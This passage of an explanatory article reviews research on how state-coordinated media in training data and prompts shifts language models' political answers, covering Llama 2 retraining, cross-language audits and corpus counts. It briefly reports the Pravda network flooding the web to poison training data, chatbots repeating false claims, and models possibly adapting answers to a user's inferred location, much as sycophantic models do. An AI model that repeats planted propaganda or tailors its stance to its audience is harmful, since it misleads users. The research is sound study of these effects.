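A larger gap is that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic may use web data other than CulturaX, which is a public corpus. They could also have noticed the state text and removed it.

### Phrases that commercial models complete

The second study looked for traces of the same text in closed models. Waight and colleagues used LASSO, a statistical method that keeps only the most informative items from a long list, to pick 2,000 distinctive phrases. Half came from state-coordinated media and half from general web text in CulturaX. They gave each model the first half of a phrase and asked it to continue, with settings that made it always choose the most probable next token.

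A phrase counted as memorised if the edit distance between the model's ending and the real one, adjusted for length, was below 0.4. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one text into the other. At this threshold, a model could get about three characters wrong in a ten-character ending.

The original study tested GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 3 and Claude Sonnet 3. They completed between 3% and 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for general web text. This makes it unlikely that the companies had removed all state-coordinated text from the training data. The percentages don't measure how much of it the models trained on, because models memorise a phrase more easily when it is repeated many times in the training data.

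The models could have guessed some of the completions, since official language is formulaic. The general web phrases are an imperfect control for guessing because commercial models may well have trained on them too, so the comparison can't show how often a model completes a phrase that wasn't in its training data. Researchers could estimate that rate with official phrases that first appeared after a model's training ended.

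The researchers have since repeated the test on ten newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Solomon Messing, one of the co-authors, reports that the newer models memorised far more of both kinds of text, and that they again memorised state phrases at a rate equal to or above that for general ones. Larger models usually memorise more, but changes to the test may explain part of the rise. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the newer models could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older ones, and were told to continue the text without comment. The scoring program also now accepts the right ending anywhere in the reply, so a longer reply has more chances to match. An unrelated passage would rarely match by accident, but a reply that repeated several official slogans might.

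The phrases a model has memorised show what was in its training data, but not what opinions it will express. A model can complete a slogan about the party's leadership and still criticise the party when asked about it.

### Training Llama 2 on scripted news

To find out what state-coordinated text does to a model's answers, Waight and colleagues trained a model on it. They continued the pretraining of Meta's Llama 2 13B on three collections of Chinese documents:

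- scripted news articles;
- other news from state-controlled media;
- general Chinese web text from CulturaX.

They then asked the models about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics, and compared each answer with one from a copy of Llama 2 that had the instruction fine-tuning but none of the extra documents. They measured how often the further-trained model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government, so 50% means no difference. After training on only 6,400 scripted documents, the model gave the more favourable answer to nearly 80% of prompts in Chinese.

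One prompt was whether China is an autocracy. Before the extra training, the model replied in Chinese that it is, and that the central government holds power. Afterwards, it replied that China is a democratic country and that its socialist system is a form of democracy.

The two other collections address the objection that any Chinese text would have had this effect. Scripted news moved the answers more than other state news did, and other state news moved them more than general web text did. But *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that all three made the answers more favourable, so part of the shift doesn't depend on state news as such. The general text also contained some official writing. At the rate found in the first study, a random 6,400 documents from CulturaX would include about 105 that match state-coordinated media.

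The controls account less well for subject matter. Scripted news is mostly about Chinese politics and random web pages are not, so the collections differ in topic as well as stance. The comparison with other state news helps, since both are news, but a stricter control would be Chinese-language reporting on the same events by outlets outside government control. If training on those reports made the answers less favourable, the stance of the text would be responsible.

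The 80% measures how often the further-trained model's answer was more favourable to the government than the original model's, not how much more favourable it was. If every answer from the original model scored 3 out of 10 for favourability and every answer from the further-trained model scored 4, the share would be 100%, even though both models would still be critical of the government.

Waight and colleagues warn that models are more sensitive to documents added recently. Tice and colleagues found the same for base models trained on documents about AI. Llama 2 was also trained mostly on English, so the new documents probably had little Chinese political text to compete with. A model trained on a great deal of Chinese throughout pretraining would probably shift less for each state article, but its training data would also contain many more of them. The shift did appear in a model with instruction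 fine-tuning, unlike most of the preference that Graf and colleagues planted in their largest models.

The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share tokens with the training text. It was weaker for English prompts than for Chinese ones, so the researchers could test closed models by comparing their answers in the two languages. If ChatGPT and Claude trained on similar text, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

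### The same question in Chinese and English

The fourth study asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 3 and Claude Sonnet 3 politically sensitive questions, once in each language. Google Translate put the two answers into the same language, and a language model then picked the one that was more favourable to the leader, institution or country in the question. For every model, the answers to the Chinese prompts were on the whole more favourable to China's leaders and institutions.

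The original study used models from OpenAI and Anthropic as judges, so Waight and colleagues also asked nine people to compare GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which prompt had produced each one. On questions about China, they found the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons, but on other questions their choices were close to chance. This makes it unlikely that GPT-3.5 is simply more polite or positive in Chinese, or that the translation software softens criticism in general.

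A fifth study used questions that people had really asked, taken from WildChat and Chinese question-and-answer platforms. The pattern held, so it doesn't depend on how the researchers phrased their prompts. The audits also found that answers to questions about Russia and North Korea were more favourable in Chinese. That would be consistent with the influence of Chinese official media if they portray those governments kindly, but the researchers didn't train a model to test it.

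#### Newer models

Waight and colleagues' article spent almost a year and a half in peer review, and by publication the companies had essentially retired the models they had tested. They therefore reran the audit on nine newer models. *Model Audit* describes 828 prompts about leaders, countries and institutions in six nations, with a panel of six language models judging the answers. All nine models were still more favourable to China when prompted in Chinese.

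In the original study, an answer that declined to discuss a leader usually lost to one that did, so a model that refused more often in one language could appear to have a political slant. In the rerun, the researchers dropped every prompt that a model refused in either language. This removes the distortion, but it also excludes 22.5% of prompts for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 23.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and these may be the most sensitive ones.

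DeepSeek V4 Pro shows what a comparison between languages can miss. Its Chinese answers about China won only 59% of the time, because its English answers were already strongly favourable. To compare models directly, the researchers also had judges choose between answers from different models in the same language. They combined all the results with the Bradley–Terry method, which gives each entry a strength such that

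P(*A* beats *B*) = *A* / (*A* + *B*)

*Cross-Model Audit* compares 18 entries, each one model in one language, with the average entry. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages. Its odds were about 40 times the average, so its answer would be more favourable than an average entry's about 98% of the time.

#### Other reasons for a gap between languages

Factors other than state-coordinated text could also explain why Chinese prompts get more favorable answers about Beijing. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that training data, supported languages and moderation rules all vary with a model's region of origin, and that their effects are hard to separate in a closed model. Regulation is an obvious candidate for DeepSeek because, as *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes, Chinese rules require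 companies to restrict politically sensitive content. Those rules can't directly explain the results for ChatGPT and Claude, so audits of American models are more informative.

Even for American models, the gap has several possible explanations. Developers may have used different post-training examples in each language. A model may also infer from the language that the user lives in China and adapt its answer, as sycophantic models adapt to a user's stated views. Chinese-language web text also includes a lot of writing by people who aren't officials but who support the government or avoid criticising it. The audits found the gap where the Llama experiment predicted it, but they can't show how much of it comes from state media.

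### Press freedom in 37 other countries

If state control of the media produces the gap, the gap should be wider in countries with tighter control. The sixth study tested this in 37 countries that each have one dominant language and are home to at least 70% of its speakers. The 70% threshold excludes languages such as Spanish, whose text comes from many countries with different media systems, so no single government could have shaped most of it.

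*Cross-National Audit* describes roughly 135 questions per country on its leaders and institutions, each asked in English and in the country's language. Waight and colleagues compared the share of answers that were more favourable in the local language with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. Models were more favourable in the local language where the press was less free. For countries with the freest media, answers in the two languages differed little, and for some the local-language answers were slightly less favourable. For the newer models, Messing reports a correlation of −0.89 across 38 countries, including China as a reference point.

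This result suggests that the earlier findings aren't explained by something peculiar to Chinese. It also makes quirks of translation a less likely cause, since they would have to correlate with press freedom across dozens of languages. However, the study is correlational, as Waight and colleagues state. Countries with little press freedom may also have laws against insulting officials, citizens who keep their criticism offline, and languages with so little web text that models handle them badly.

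The researchers count some of these as media control, arguing that a government affects training data when it bans critical reporting as well as when it writes its own. The Llama experiment added official text and removed nothing, so it tested only the effect of what governments write. Missing criticism makes it especially hard to trace an opinion to documents, because searches and influence scores can't find articles that nobody published.

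### State media in other languages

Waight and colleagues searched training data only for Chinese state text. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) provide counts for many more languages, along with a dataset of 118 million state media articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. They used State Media Monitor, a database that classifies outlets by how much their government controls them, to build a list of the outlets' web addresses. They then extracted every page from those addresses in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public corpora of web text for training language models. The table gives some of the results for FineWeb-2, which covers languages other than English.

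| Language | Pages in the corpus | Share from state media | Part of that share from state-controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 1.6 million | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Turkish | 95 million | 3.4% | 91.4% |
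| Vietnamese | 61 million | 2.0% | 97.8% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

The remaining state media pages come from editorially independent broadcasters or outlets without a classification. The distinction matters for Norwegian, for example, where a public broadcaster supplies a large part of the written web but the government does not choose what it publishes.

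State media's share is highest in languages with little web text, where one or two outlets can supply a noticeable part of the text a model trains on. Russian and Chinese state media publish far more in total, but other writing in those languages dilutes their share. In English, state media of all kinds makes up only 0.2% to 0.6% of pages in each crawl.

The 0.2% for Chinese is about an eighth of the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. The two studies used different corpora, but the method probably accounts for much of the gap. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues counted any page with enough of the same wording, including reposts. The outlet count also leaves out government websites, and two groups of these (the gov.cn addresses and chinacourt.org) supply 1.65% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX. Counting only the outlets' web addresses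 can therefore miss most of the official text in a corpus.

The share of state-controlled text in a language also doesn't show which way that text leans. Li and colleagues follow State Media Monitor in classing both Xinhua, the Chinese news agency, and the US-funded Radio Free Asia as state-controlled. The two would describe Beijing's policies very differently, so a high share for Uyghur could include writing on both sides. To connect these counts with the audit of 37 countries, a researcher would need to measure each government's share of the text in its own language and check whether that share predicts the slant of the chatbots' answers better than press freedom does. Nobody seems to have done this.

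The make-up of the crawls changes for reasons unrelated to propaganda. Among state media pages in English, the proportion from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The sharp rise at the end came mostly from independent publishers blocking web crawlers. The figures depend on how State Media Monitor classifies outlets, and with its 2022 labels the proportion rises from 33% to 82%.

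#### State media that a chatbot reads while answering

State media in a model's prompt can also influence its answers, without any training. Li and colleagues gave four models passages from state media, then asked them which country owns disputed territories such as Crimea. Across 16 combinations of model and source, the passages lowered the models' agreement with Wikipedia in eight, made little difference in six and raised it in two. The answers moved toward the claims of the country whose media the model was given, most strongly when the passages were in English.

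A user who sees a chatbot repeat an official claim can't tell whether it learned the claim in training or found it through web search. Deleting documents from the training data would affect only the first case.

### A class of sources, not a document

The six studies are good evidence that state-coordinated media, as a class, influences what models answer. The evidence is strongest for Llama 2, because researchers changed its training text and saw its answers change. For ChatGPT and Claude, they infer the influence from memorised phrases and from a gap between answers in different languages that is consistent with the Llama 2 experiment. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't give the size of the effect, because nobody outside the companies knows how much of this text the models trained on or how much of the gap would remain without it.

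None of the studies traces a model's opinions to a single document. The Llama experiment added documents thousands at a time and didn't measure the effect of each one. Official wording also appears on so many pages that removing one Xinhua report would almost certainly not change a model's answers.

Researchers could test how state media affects a whole pretraining run by using a fully open model trained on a lot of Chinese text. They would find the matching documents as Waight and colleagues did, then retrain one copy of the model without them and another without an equal number of random political documents. Asking both models the same questions in Chinese and English would show whether removing the matching documents narrows the gap between the answers in the two languages, which an audit of a closed model can't show.

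### Filtering Russian-language text

At least one developer, the Latvian company Tilde, already removes state propaganda from its training data. It trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 34 European languages, using sources that included CulturaX and FineWeb-2. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers filtered the Russian text in two steps. They first dropped websites on lists of banned or disinformation sites, some of which EU law prohibits anyone from distributing. The remaining text still contained what the developers considered anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so they sorted the text into 200 topics with an algorithm that groups documents by the words they tend to share, and deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. The second step removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

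Their main reason was deliberate manipulation, which goes further than the largely unintended influence that Waight and colleagues describe. They cite investigations of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to flood language models' training data than to reach readers. They also cite an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their responses. The chatbots may have found some of the articles through web search, which a training filter can't prevent.

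Filtering by topic removes an exiled Russian journalist's report on the war along with a state broadcaster's, so the model is trained on less Russian text about these subjects from every side. Its answers in Russian may then depend more on what it learned about the war in other languages, since the Llama experiment showed that opinions can carry over between languages.

Bergmanis and colleagues' evaluations cover grammar, reading comprehension, exam knowledge, translation and memorisation, so they can't show whether the filtering changed the model's answers about Ukraine or NATO. Measuring that would require training a second model in the same way but without the filter, and the first took about 1.5 million processor-hours. Comparing two much smaller models, one trained with the filtered Russian text and one with the original, would be a way to start with less computation.
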